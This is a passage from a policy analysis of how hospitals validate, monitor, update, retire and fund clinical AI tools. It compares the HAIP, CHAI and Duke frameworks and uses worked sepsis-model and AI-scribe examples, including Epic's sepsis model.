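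These replies justify internal review but do not show that it is sufficient. Liability encourages a hospital to prevent harms that patients can trace to a tool, but a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed may never learn that a model was involved. Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024), in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, propose a system modelled on clinical laboratories, where hospitals and the federal government share oversight. A hospital laboratory checks its own tests but must also analyse samples from an outside body that already knows the answers. For AI, a similar body could send Duke past cases with known outcomes and compare the sepsis model's results with those of other hospitals.

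The other two frameworks cannot provide this independent check, because Duke helped create both. HAIP is led from Duke, and Pencina co-founded CHAI. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, the founding director of ABCDS Oversight, was a scientific adviser to CHAI in 2024 and 2025. When all three frameworks recommend local validation or a silent trial, they may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

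## Testing a tool before it is used on patients

HAIP, CHAI and Duke all want hospitals to test a tool on their own patients before clinicians act on its output. They differ over what counts as a test, and only Duke has a committee that must see the result. None of them states how well a tool has to perform.

### What each framework requires

HAIP's fifth decision point starts with the quality of the data. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that health records are messy and staff need a lot of time to check them for bias and errors. Some bias is hard to see. An ethics expert described patients who are sicker than others because society shuts them out of care. Their poor health looks normal in the records, so a model can learn to treat it as normal.

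Next comes validation on live data. Interviewees described silent trials, comparisons of the model's output with patients' charts, and pilots on a small group of patients. This could take many months. They thought past records might not be enough, because the recorded diagnosis may itself be wrong. One organisation had several doctors judge the same cases, then checked whether the model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. The employee who described this method said it had no "defined line" for success.

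The people who evaluated algorithms were typically administrators who knew too little about patient care, so HAIP's interviewees insisted that clinicians take part. To reduce risk further, they proposed that hospitals define which patients the tool is for, set performance thresholds and introduce the tool gradually.

Finally, the hospital decides whether to go ahead. Organisations abandoned tools that cost too much, did not work with their other systems or failed in a pilot. One dropped a model after a silent trial showed the benefit would not justify the cost. Others may never make this decision. A regulatory expert thought most health systems that switch on a new feature in their record software do so without governance review.

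The 2023 blueprint sets out less procedure. A test on last year's records might satisfy CHAI's demand for validation on local data or under local conditions. CHAI also suggests simulating several days of a ward's work to estimate the benefit staff could achieve in practice. It might show, for example, that sepsis alerts would arrive faster than nurses could answer them.

A year later, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) went into much more detail. Its *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) has more than 140 questions for the review before a small pilot. A "reporter" collects the evidence and a "reviewer" marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. One question is whether every input will be available when the model runs, since staff may enter some diagnosis codes only after the patient has gone home. Another is whether a simpler rule would work as well. The reviewer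 also judges whether the results are acceptable by external and internal standards, which CHAI does not name. CHAI describes the checklist "not as a binary pass-fail assessment" but as a way to weigh risks and benefits. The accompanying guide (Coalition for Health AI, 2024) places local validation and staff training before the pilot.

Duke's Real-World Readiness checkpoint falls between the silent evaluation and the first use by clinicians. Duke Health asks on its Fast Track form for results on safety, efficacy and fairness from prospective data, which the team collects as care happens. It also asks for an assessment of missing data, a chart review on a small, representative group of patients, and a fact sheet for users. Teams also submit their criteria for updating or retiring the tool. Asking for these criteria before launch is sensible because people find it easier to define failure before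 they depend on a tool. Duke may ask for more evidence when a high-risk tool takes the longer route.

| | HAIP's fifth decision point | CHAI's 2023 blueprint | Duke's Real-World Readiness checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Check for bias and errors | Record the data's origin and limits | Assess data flow, quality and missing values |
| Local test | Silent trial, chart comparison or pilot | Validation on local data or under local conditions | Results from live data, plus a chart review |
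| Subgroups | Test on underserved groups and on a large, representative sample | Check for unequal performance before deployment | Report results on fairness and equity |
| Minimum performance | The hospital should set its own | No figure; outcomes must be no worse than the status quo | No figure; the team justifies its choice of measures |
| After a poor result | Adjust the tool or abandon it | Left open | The committee can withhold permission |

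### A sepsis alert that misses more than promised

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, of whom 600 develop sepsis. A vendor offers a model with a reported sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 85%. The hospital runs it on last year's records and finds the same specificity but a sensitivity of 60%. Each admission counts once, however many times the model flags the patient.

| | With the vendor's figures | On the hospital's records |
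|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged | 480 | 360 |
| Sepsis patients missed | 120 | 240 |
| False alerts | 1,410 | 1,410 |
| All alerts | 1,890 | 1,770 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 25% | 20% |

This model would miss twice as many patients as the vendor predicted, but nurses who used it would notice little wrong. They would get slightly fewer alerts than predicted, and the share of correct alerts would be only five points lower. A hospital that tracked only positive predictive value could easily overlook the missed patients.

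The results also differ between groups. Sixty of the 600 sepsis patients belong to one ethnic group, and the model flagged 27 of them, or 45%. With so few cases, the estimate is imprecise. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p among n patients is:

1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n] = 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.13

The true sensitivity for this group could therefore be anywhere from about 32% to 58%. Among the other 540 sepsis patients, the model flagged 333, or 62%. The 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the model probably works less well for this group, but the real difference could be between 3 and 30 points. To reduce the margin for the group's sensitivity to five points, the hospital would need about 380 cases from the group, which would take more than six years to collect.

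If the hospital compared ten groups, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons would look statistically significant, even if the model worked equally well for everyone. A gap found by searching for the worst result therefore deserves more caution than one the hospital had a reason to expect.

A silent trial would not answer this question quickly, because in two months the hospital would see about 100 sepsis cases, only ten of them in this group, and the margin of error for the group would be about 30 percentage points. The hospital needs both past records, which provide more cases, and live data, which show how the model behaves in current conditions. HAIP recommends a large sample, and Duke recommends a small one for its chart review, but neither specifies a number of cases.

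A hospital that followed HAIP's advice would compare the 60% with a minimum it had already set. If it had required 70%, the model would fail. The hospital could then abandon the model or lower the score that triggers an alert. If a lower score restored the sensitivity to 80% but cut the specificity to 70%, there would be 3,300 alerts, of which only about one in seven would be correct. Interviewees also suggested adjusting the alert threshold where performance differs between groups. That would find more sepsis in the group for which the model performs badly, but it would also produce more false alerts for those patients. It would also mean treating patients differently by ethnicity, and the reviewer who used CHAI's checklist would have to ask whether that was clinically justified.

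If the hospital had set no threshold, HAIP's advice would not settle the decision. The people at the meeting would have to choose, and anyone who wanted the model could argue that it was better than nothing.

CHAI's blueprint uses the status quo as its baseline for safety, so that argument is worth checking. Suppose staff had already begun treating 200 of the 360 flagged patients when the alert appeared. The model would then give useful early warning for the other 160, or one patient for every 11 alerts. If that improved care overall, the model could meet the baseline despite falling short of its advertised sensitivity. But it would not meet the baseline if nurses neglected other work to answer the 1,410 false alerts, or assumed that patients without an alert were well. The hospital could not learn how the alerts would affect care from a test on old records, because nobody acted on the alerts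 in that test.

Using CHAI's later checklist, the reporter would record the 45%, its margin of error and the small sample. In CHAI's worked example, an asthma tool for children has reduced emergency admissions overall, but Black patients have more of them than other groups at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the fairness criterion as partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why. The sepsis model would probably get a similar mark. The hospital's leaders would then have a clear record of the problem but would still need to decide what to do.

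At Duke, the project team would have to confirm the result on live data before the checkpoint. The team would explain what was likely to happen to the 240 patients the model missed and recommend whether to proceed. The committee, made up of people outside the project, would have to agree before nurses saw any alerts. It could refuse, or let a few wards use the model while the team collected more cases from the group with the poor result. It could also ask the team to add a minimum sensitivity to its criteria for retiring the model.

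### Whether to fix a pass mark

The lack of a minimum standard extends beyond these three frameworks. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that the main reporting standards for medical AI specify what a study must disclose, but not what result a tool needs before anyone tries it. The paper proposes a set of tests, and each one with a default threshold gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive that accounts for the uncertainty of the estimate.

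They tried this on seven health datasets, one of which contained 99,492 records from people with diabetes. The model's predictions stayed stable when the same information was coded in different ways, so it passed that test. It failed two others because its accuracy varied widely between subgroups and moving the threshold changed the decision for up to 49% of patients. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown either failure.

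The inconclusive verdict would fit the invented hospital's case. Bellibatlu and colleagues correct for the number of tests they run. If the hospital applied the same correction to ten subgroups, the 17-point gap would no longer be statistically significant. The hospital could not be sure from that evidence whether the model was fair, so it would have a good reason to collect more cases.

*AEGIS*, the threshold-based system that its developers contrast with Duke's committee, has another useful feature, a hard minimum combined with a higher reference level. If the hospital set these at 50% and 70%, a sensitivity of 60% would lead to a clinical review instead of an automatic answer. A committee could do the same without buying any software.

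A national pass mark would be harder to justify. A model that finds 60% of cases may help overstretched nurses on one ward but do harm on another if nurses there become less watchful because they expect it to find every case. Bellibatlu and colleagues took their default thresholds from published research, which cannot account for how many alerts a particular ward can handle. Their datasets include population surveys and data on 303 heart patients from 1989, so the results do not show whether tools that pass will help patients in a working hospital.

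These objections do not apply to a threshold that a hospital chooses for itself and writes down before it sees the results. HAIP comes closest to recommending this. Writing the threshold down first takes almost no effort, and it prevents a team from deciding afterwards that whatever the model achieved was good enough.

### The case of Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large supplier of health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially lower than the figure Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher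 score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reported that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all stays. By these figures, only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The invented model in the last example is better on both counts.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what the model was supposed to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise, and the two sides also differed over when sepsis begins. A vendor's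 figure can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to what a hospital will find, so a hospital needs to know how the vendor defined sepsis and its onset as well as the model's sensitivity.

Michigan's result was not typical of every hospital either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is quite good. A hospital could not have predicted from a single outside test how well the model would perform on its own patients.

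Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), this version uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, they chose the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

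| Health system | AUC | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. For true cases, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or antibiotics, depending on the site. CHAI recommends this kind of comparison with the status quo, and the result suggests that staff could learn something new from the alerts. The researchers also found no sign that the model performed much better or worse for any group defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity alone.

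The differences between sites are still large enough to justify local validation. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold score of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet four in five of its alerts were false because only about 2% of its patients had sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of such models, warns against relying on AUC and recommends checking sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold staff will use.

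The results in the table look better than a nurse might find them, because the table counts each visit once but the model computes a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted individual scores above the threshold, a hospital had to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by suppressing repeats for, say, eight hours, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. A hospital that compares its results with a vendor's needs to know how the vendor counted.

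Second, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of the total. Doctors may have recognised many of the excluded patients on arrival, but a hospital should not expect the model to detect them.

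The study also shows how hard it is to test a tool that a hospital already uses. All four sites depended on the first version's alerts, so they could not run both versions silently and instead switched to the second and measured it in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so some alerts could have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

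By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Those still using the first may have local reasons to keep it, but they need recent results from their own patients to justify that choice. Such results are rare for medical AI in general. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), including HAIP's Mark Sendak, call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap in knowledge.

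### Testing a tool that drafts visit notes

A sepsis model is fairly easy to score, because a patient either meets the chosen definition or does not. An AI scribe is harder to score because it has no single correct output, and two good doctors who saw the same patient would write different notes. Several questions in CHAI's checklist therefore do not apply to a scribe, such as those on the decision threshold and on whether predicted risks match actual rates.

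Many other demands still carry over. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (2026) argues that existing reporting standards already cover several things a hospital should document about a language model, including the origin of the data, the model's version, its performance for different groups and how people work with it. A hospital can apply these to a scribe with some adaptation.

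| Demand | For a sepsis model | For an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Local test | Run it on the hospital's past admissions | Run it on recordings of the hospital's own visits |
| Standard of comparison | An agreed definition of sepsis | A list of facts that clinicians agree the note must contain |
| Errors to count | False alerts and missed cases | False statements and omissions |
| Subgroups | Sensitivity by ethnicity, age and so on | Errors and omissions by accent, language or speech impairment |
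| Alert threshold | The score that triggers an alert | Does not apply |
| Silent trial | Log alerts that nobody sees | Produce drafts that nobody files |

The list of facts can replace the missing right answer. Suppose clinicians listen to 200 recorded visits and write down ten important facts from each, such as a new symptom or a change of dose. The scribe records 1,880 of these 2,000 facts correctly, gets 20 wrong and leaves out 100. It also adds 15 statements that nobody made. Of the 1,915 statements that the clinicians check in the notes, 98% are correct, but this figure doesn't count the omissions. The notes correctly record only 94% of the 2,000 facts.

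The first figure resembles positive predictive value and the second sensitivity. A hospital needs both, as it does for the sepsis model, because a vendor could make its scribe look more accurate by having it write less. The hospital also has to consider how serious each mistake is. Leaving out a penicillin allergy is far worse than leaving out a sore elbow, although each counts as one omission.

Clinicians will not always agree on which facts belong on the list. The method from HAIP's interviews could help. Two clinicians would make their lists separately, and the hospital would measure how often they agreed before it counted any omission as the scribe's error.

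Omissions need special attention because doctors are less likely to catch them. A doctor can see a false statement on the screen, but to notice an omission she has to remember what the patient said. Doctors' corrections during a pilot will therefore probably understate the omissions. Duke researchers found similar gaps in drafted replies to patients.

CHAI and Duke cover this only in part. One question on CHAI's checklist is whether the hospital has a procedure for disclosing "misses, errors, or hallucinations" and explaining them to users. That includes omissions, but only how to report them, not how many are acceptable. Duke's form covers hallucinations and missed cases but does not mention omissions by name, though a team could reasonably treat an omission as a missed case. The performance measures that HAIP's interviewees commonly used, such as sensitivity and specificity, all depend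 on each case having a right answer.

CHAI's scale of clinical risk also fits scribes poorly. It runs from I to IV, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the tool's output affects treatment. A sepsis alert would be in class III if it drives care and class II if it only informs care. A scribe in a routine clinic would probably be in class I, if the scale applies to it at all, because its notes contain no recommendations. But another doctor may rely on the note months later without having heard the conversation.

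A hospital can run a silent trial of a scribe, but the trial is more visible to patients than one of a sepsis model because it requires recording real conversations. The hospital therefore needs to tell patients about the test, even if no draft ever reaches their records. The trial should also include visits with interpreters, since a scribe that works well for English speakers may leave out much of what other patients say.

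Even a careful test can miss rare, dangerous mistakes. If the clinicians find none in 200 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because a sample that size would miss them 5% of the time at that rate. A health system with 100,000 visits a year could then have up to about 1,500 dangerous notes a year. This is a good reason to start with a few clinicians who agree to check every draft closely, as HAIP's advice on gradual introduction implies.

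The results also apply only to the version that the hospital tested. A vendor can replace the language model behind a scribe while the product's name and screen stay the same. The new model may be better, or it may be a compressed version that costs less to run and makes more mistakes. CHAI's checklist has a column for the version of both the application and the model, so there is at least a record of what the reviewer approved. The hospital can then require the vendor by contract to give notice of any change, and keep its 200 recordings, with the patients' permission, to test the replacement. On Duke's form, teams document changes that could affect a tool's regulatory position. The form's examples include new inputs, a new screen and a new threshold, but not a new underlying model, which is probably the most important change for a scribe.

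## Monitoring, updating and retiring a tool

When a hospital approves a sepsis model, it approves one version based on evidence from one period. HAIP's last two decision points, on monitoring and on updating or retiring a tool, cover what happens after approval. Published guidance covers this stage least. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI. Of these frameworks, 84% covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

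### Three kinds of monitoring

The people whom Kim and colleagues interviewed described three kinds of monitoring, each with its own blind spot.

| Kind | What a hospital might track for a sepsis model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Sensitivity, positive predictive value, changes in the input data | Nurses who ignore accurate alerts |
| Operational | Whether nurses see the alerts and respond | Wrong alerts that nurses follow faithfully |
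| Outcome | Time to antibiotics, deaths, staff satisfaction | Whether the model caused the change |

Technical drift can have mundane causes. An expert on bias mentioned a new format for diagnosis codes and a switch between X-ray machines. Whether a hospital notices a decline depends partly on which measure it tracks. One of the sepsis experiments in *AEGIS*, the paper on threshold-based oversight, used deliberately corrupted training data. The model's sensitivity fell from 82% to 43%, but its AUC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912. The AUC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed almost nothing.

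The main operational problem was staff turnover, because new staff may not know that a tool exists. Newly launched tools also draw attention away from older ones. Figures on use can be ambiguous too. If doctors used to edit 60% of an AI scribe's drafts and now edit 30%, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

Outcome monitoring can make up for some of this. One team planned to track referrals and long-term depression instead of its model's accuracy, because a patient who gets help may never have the outcome the model predicted. But hospitals usually introduce an algorithm together with a treatment protocol and new duties for staff, so they can't easily tell which of these affected outcomes. A regulatory expert thought most health systems were bad at tracking outcomes of any kind.

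### How often to check, and whose job it is

Interviewees described review intervals ranging from round-the-clock monitoring to once every three years. One expert wanted every algorithm checked quarterly. Others suggested a channel for staff to report problems, although a technical employee doubted that users could work out what had gone wrong.

Interviewees also reported that nobody was clearly responsible for this work. The clinician who had led a project often had a full-time job already. One clinician proposed sharing the responsibility among a clinical owner, the developer or vendor, and a statistician, and thought the statistician was usually missing. Many interviewees had never updated or retired a model.

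In its 2023 blueprint, CHAI wanted monitoring to raise an alarm when the input data, the tool's output or users' behaviour shifted. Hospitals should decide in advance how to respond, because there may be no time for debate when a tool affects many people. They could shut it down or, for example, pause its use. CHAI also wanted central reporting, so that hospitals could find rare faults together. Updates should not make people and tools work less well together. A new version of the sepsis model could be more accurate overall and still do harm if it made mistakes on patients for whom nurses had learned to trust the old one.

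CHAI acknowledged that most monitoring was still manual, and it left the frequency of updates to later guidance. It has since issued *Responsible AI Checkpoint 3* (2025), a checklist for the deployment and monitoring stage. CHAI's guide to testing sepsis models, the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, suggests setting performance limits that trigger an update. Beside each measure, it has spaces for how often to monitor it and whether the developer or the hospital should do so. In the pre-deployment part, CHAI left both spaces blank for some measures, including sensitivity and positive predictive value.

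At Duke, the project team decides most of these details itself in the monitoring plan that Duke Health asks for at the Real-World Readiness checkpoint. The plan also includes the criteria for updating or retiring the tool. At the later Sustained Impact checkpoint, Duke Health asks for a current report on performance, clinical impact and adoption, the same three areas that HAIP's monitoring covers. The team also provides a small chart review and, if needed, a revised monitoring plan.

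The Fast Track version of the later form has no question about how the team's results compare with its earlier retirement criteria. The committee could easily make that comparison, and it should, because a team whose tool meets those criteria will be tempted to ask for more time. Neither form sets a minimum frequency or a number of cases.

Some changes should prompt a check before the next scheduled one. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposal for heart-related AI, recommends reassessing a tool after a new version, a new device, a change in the input data or patient population, or a redesign of the workflow. This would apply when a vendor replaces the language model behind a scribe, but the hospital would have to know about the replacement. The paper also recommends that each tool have a named clinical owner and that each hospital keep its own record of the version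 in use.

### How long it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the sepsis model from the previous section had performed as its vendor promised, with 1,890 alerts a year, of which 25% were correct. The share then falls to 20%. A hospital that compares two periods might accept a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). The number of alerts it must review in each period is:

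n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80] ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two shares. The formula divides by the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many alerts.

The hospital would need about seven months to collect 1,090 alerts. A hospital a fifth of its size, with 378 alerts a year, would need almost three years. At ten minutes a chart, reviewing each period's alerts would take a clinician about 180 hours. Larger drops in performance can be detected much sooner.

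| Fall in the share of correct alerts | Alerts to review in each period | Time at 1,890 alerts a year | Time at 378 alerts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 25% to 20% | 1,090 | 7 months | Almost 3 years |
| From 25% to 15% | 250 | 7 weeks | 8 months |
| From 25% to 10% | 100 | Under 3 weeks | 3 months |

The fall to 20% would add only about 55 false alerts in those seven months, but it could also come with more missed patients. In the earlier example, a similar fall went with twice as many, 240 a year instead of 120. If the same happened here, the large hospital would miss about 70 extra patients before it had enough alerts to be reasonably sure of the fall. The small hospital would also miss about 70 extra patients, but over almost three years.

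A fixed interval suits neither hospital well. If the large hospital compared one quarter with the next, it would have about 470 alerts in each and a 45% chance of detecting the fall. The small one would have about 95 alerts in each and a 13% chance. A quarterly report showing no fall would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred, especially at the small hospital. Frequent tests also produce false alarms. With 52 models, as Duke had in 2022, quarterly tests at the 5% level would give about ten significant results a year by chance, half of them apparent falls.

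A three-year interval would give the small hospital enough alerts, but a collapse to 10% could go undiscovered for years even though three months of data would have revealed it. It makes more sense to check often for large failures and let the data build up before testing for small ones.

Hospitals can collect alerts faster by pooling them. Five small hospitals with the same model would together collect 1,090 alerts in seven months, if they used the same version, threshold and definition of sepsis. Pooling would work well for detecting a fault that affects them all, such as a bad update from the vendor, but it would be slow to reveal a local one. If the share of correct alerts fell to 10% at one hospital and stayed at 25% at the other four, the pooled figure would fall only to 22%, and the group would need about 20 months to detect the drop. The affected hospital could find the problem alone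 in three months, so each hospital should keep checking its own figures.

Incident reports cannot replace these comparisons, because no single false alert or missed patient reveals a gradual decline in a tool's performance. *AEGIS* makes the same point about the FDA's database of harm from medical devices, where such a decline is not a reportable event.

### Why retraining can backfire

A technical employee told Kim and colleagues that once a model is in use, a hospital can't simply respond to drift by retraining it on recent patients, because "the model itself changes healthcare".

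Suppose 40 out of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of temperature, pulse and blood results used to develop sepsis. A model trained on their records predicts a 40% risk for that pattern, and the hospital sets the alert threshold at 30%. Nurses respond to the alerts, doctors start antibiotics early, and only 20 in 100 now develop sepsis. If the hospital retrains the model on these newer records without accounting for the early treatment, it will predict a 20% risk for the same pattern. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, treatment starts later, and the risk rises back towards 40%.

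The error can also go the other way, because alerts may prompt orders that some definitions of sepsis use as criteria. More of the flagged patients are then labeled as having sepsis, and the retrained model overestimates the risk for similar patients.

Monitoring has the same problem. In the example, the share of correct alerts for this group would halve even though care improved, so a hospital would be wrong to retire the model for that reason. To reduce the risk of this mistake, it could record what staff did after each alert and ask chart reviewers whether the patient already showed signs of serious infection at the time. Comparing these patients with similar ones who had no alert would give a clearer answer, but the hospital would have to withhold warnings from some patients.

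Interviewees wanted to find the cause of a problem before changing the model. If a tool still performed well but staff used it less, one expert would keep it running and talk to about half a dozen users. Those users might be tired of alerts or dislike the screen, and retraining the model would fix neither. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, recommends that hospitals validate a model again after changing it substantially.

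### Automatic thresholds and human review

A committee that reviews tools periodically may respond too late when a tool fails between reviews. *AEGIS* implies this in its comparison with Duke's ABCDS Oversight, for which it lists no drift test.

The *AEGIS* drift test compares 34 inputs, such as temperature, between a new batch of patients and a reference group. For each input, it uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. After correcting for the number of tests, it gives a score from 0 to 1, apparently the share of inputs that have changed. A score of 0.30 leads to closer monitoring of a new version, and a score above 0.90 triggers an alarm about the version already in use.

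The researchers tried the test on real intensive care records from two hospitals. Batches from the first hospital, which supplied the reference group, never reached 0.30. Batches of 200 patients from the second hospital reached it 11% of the time, and batches of 500 always did. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year sees 500 patients in about 18 days, and one with 2,000 sees them in three months. Both are much faster than waiting for 1,090 alerts, because the test uses data from every patient and requires no chart review. However, two hospitals may differ more than one hospital changes over time, and a smaller shift would take more patients to detect.

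The test also covers only the inputs. If a new infection made sepsis more common among patients with the same readings, the score would stay low while the model missed more cases. A high score does not prove that a model has got worse, either. When the researchers added patients from the second hospital to the training data, the score was 0.41. The retrained model's sensitivity rose from 75% to 81%, and its specificity fell from 93% to 88%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alerts the nurses can handle.

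The experiment covered 11 versions of the sepsis model. The first six passed every check. The researchers then designed scenarios to trigger particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as written, but not how well they would catch unplanned failures. A comparison with simpler rules is more informative. If the only rule had been a minimum sensitivity of 65%, the system would have stopped the last version, which had corrupted data, but approved one whose sensitivity had fallen from the reference level of 72% to 70%. Under the full set of rules, that version went to clinicians for review.

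This is a good argument for written thresholds but a weaker one for doing without a committee. Software can detect that the inputs have changed, but someone has to find out whether the laboratory bought a new instrument, the hospital opened a cancer ward or a data feed broke, because each calls for a different response. The system also depends on experts to label new cases correctly, and the researchers did not measure how much work people would have to do. They describe the two approaches as complementary, with a committee like Duke's for strategic oversight and software for daily monitoring.

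A committee can also compensate for its slowness by delegating. When it approves the sepsis model, it could authorise the on-call technical team to suspend the alerts if sensitivity falls below 50% or a data feed fails. The committee would then review the case within days. CHAI recommends fixing such responses in advance, and Duke's monitoring plan would be a natural place to record this one.

### Switching a tool off

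The worst result in *AEGIS* occurs when the version in use triggers an alarm and its replacement is rejected at the same time. The hospital then has no version it can trust and may have to do without the tool.

Kim and colleagues' interviewees gave several reasons for retiring a tool: poor performance, a safety concern, a better product, no clinical value or an end to its funding. Some had dropped software from the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic because they no longer found it useful, which is an easy case, but an operations employee described retirement in general as "really hard". It is even harder when nobody owns the tool, because no one is responsible for collecting evidence against it and presenting that evidence to the people who can switch it off. Interviewees wanted the decision made urgently, even at little notice, if a serious safety problem emerged.

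The ward also has to work without a tool once it is retired. Nurses who joined after a sepsis model's launch have never worked there without it, and their colleagues may have dropped the routine checks it replaced. The hospital should tell staff exactly when the alerts will stop, bring back the old checks before then and watch for missed cases in the following weeks. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that high-risk tools in its field have a rollback plan before launch. On its Fast Track form, Duke Health asks when a team would retire a tool but does not specifically ask how the ward would work without it.

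## Whether a tool can pay for itself

A tool is financially sustainable if the health system can fund it, its upkeep and its oversight for as long as patients depend on it. Without that funding, a hospital may have to switch off even an accurate, useful tool.

Financial sustainability differs from clinical benefit and from return on investment, which is the money a tool saves or earns, minus its cost, divided by its cost. A sepsis model that prevents deaths but saves no money has a negative return, yet it is sustainable if the hospital budgets for it every year. Software that helps a hospital bill insurers more fully may have a high return and no clinical benefit. A tool with a good five-year forecast can still be unsustainable if the hospital cannot afford the first year.

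### Money in the three frameworks

Callahan and colleagues at Stanford built on HAIP's decision points, CHAI's blueprint and Duke's ABCDS Oversight, but they say these frameworks neglect financial sustainability. They list an analysis of it as one of three elements that their own method adds.

The charge is too strong as a description of HAIP's framework, because money comes up at five of the eight decision points in the study by Kim and colleagues. Interviewees named funding as a requirement (point 2), lower costs as a measure of success (point 3), excessive cost as a reason to abandon a tool (point 5), financial results as something to monitor (point 7) and lost funding as a reason to retire a tool (point 8). But the study includes no method for estimating any of these amounts.

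CHAI went further in its blueprint, recommending that health systems start with a tool's value and warning that too much reporting could use up that value. It also said that whoever proposes a tool should work out which tasks it would add and who would do them, to support the simulations of ward work described earlier. This comes close to a method for estimating benefits, but CHAI provided no template for costs. Stanford's data science team helped to steer the blueprint, which cites the team's simulation software, so simulation was already part of CHAI's thinking before Stanford presented it as an addition.

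The criticism applies best to Duke's published forms. On its Fast Track forms, Duke Health asks for evidence on safety, fairness, usability and regulation but not for an estimate of cost. The closest item is a request for commercial plans for algorithms developed at Duke. The committee can therefore approve a Fast Track tool without seeing a budget, although Duke may still ask about money in a full review or when a department applies to buy technology. Columbia University's medical centre, by contrast, lists finance as one of four main dimensions of its AI review, alongside regulatory risk, technical security and technical support.

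Other guidance has the same gap. *Black box no more* (Stogiannos, Malik and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 35 sources on AI governance for medical imaging in the UK. Its summary table mentions cost or finance for only two of them: standards from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service, and a guide to buying radiology software. Some of the other 33 may discuss money briefly, but the table does not list it among their main points.

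HAIP and CHAI mention money but don't explain how to estimate it. A committee that has to "consider cost" can therefore write "affordable" on a form without estimating anything. To make an estimate, it has to know which costs to count, over how many years, and who will receive the savings.

### How Stanford makes its estimates

Stanford Health Care requires a FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models) assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment. In the first stage, assessors define the problem, simulate the tool's usefulness, project its finances and review its ethics. The second stage covers how to install the tool, including who will own its budget. The third covers how to test and monitor it in use.

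Callahan and colleagues published a worked example, a model that looks for undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The simulation software, APLUS, sends imaginary patients through a clinic where staff can see only so many people a day. Each patient ends up untreated, on medication or in surgery, and each result has a value, where 1 is a healthy patient without the disease. A patient with severe disease scores 0.68 with surgery and 0.6 without it, while surgery on someone without the disease scores 0.7. The team then calculates how much of the possible benefit the clinic would achieve:

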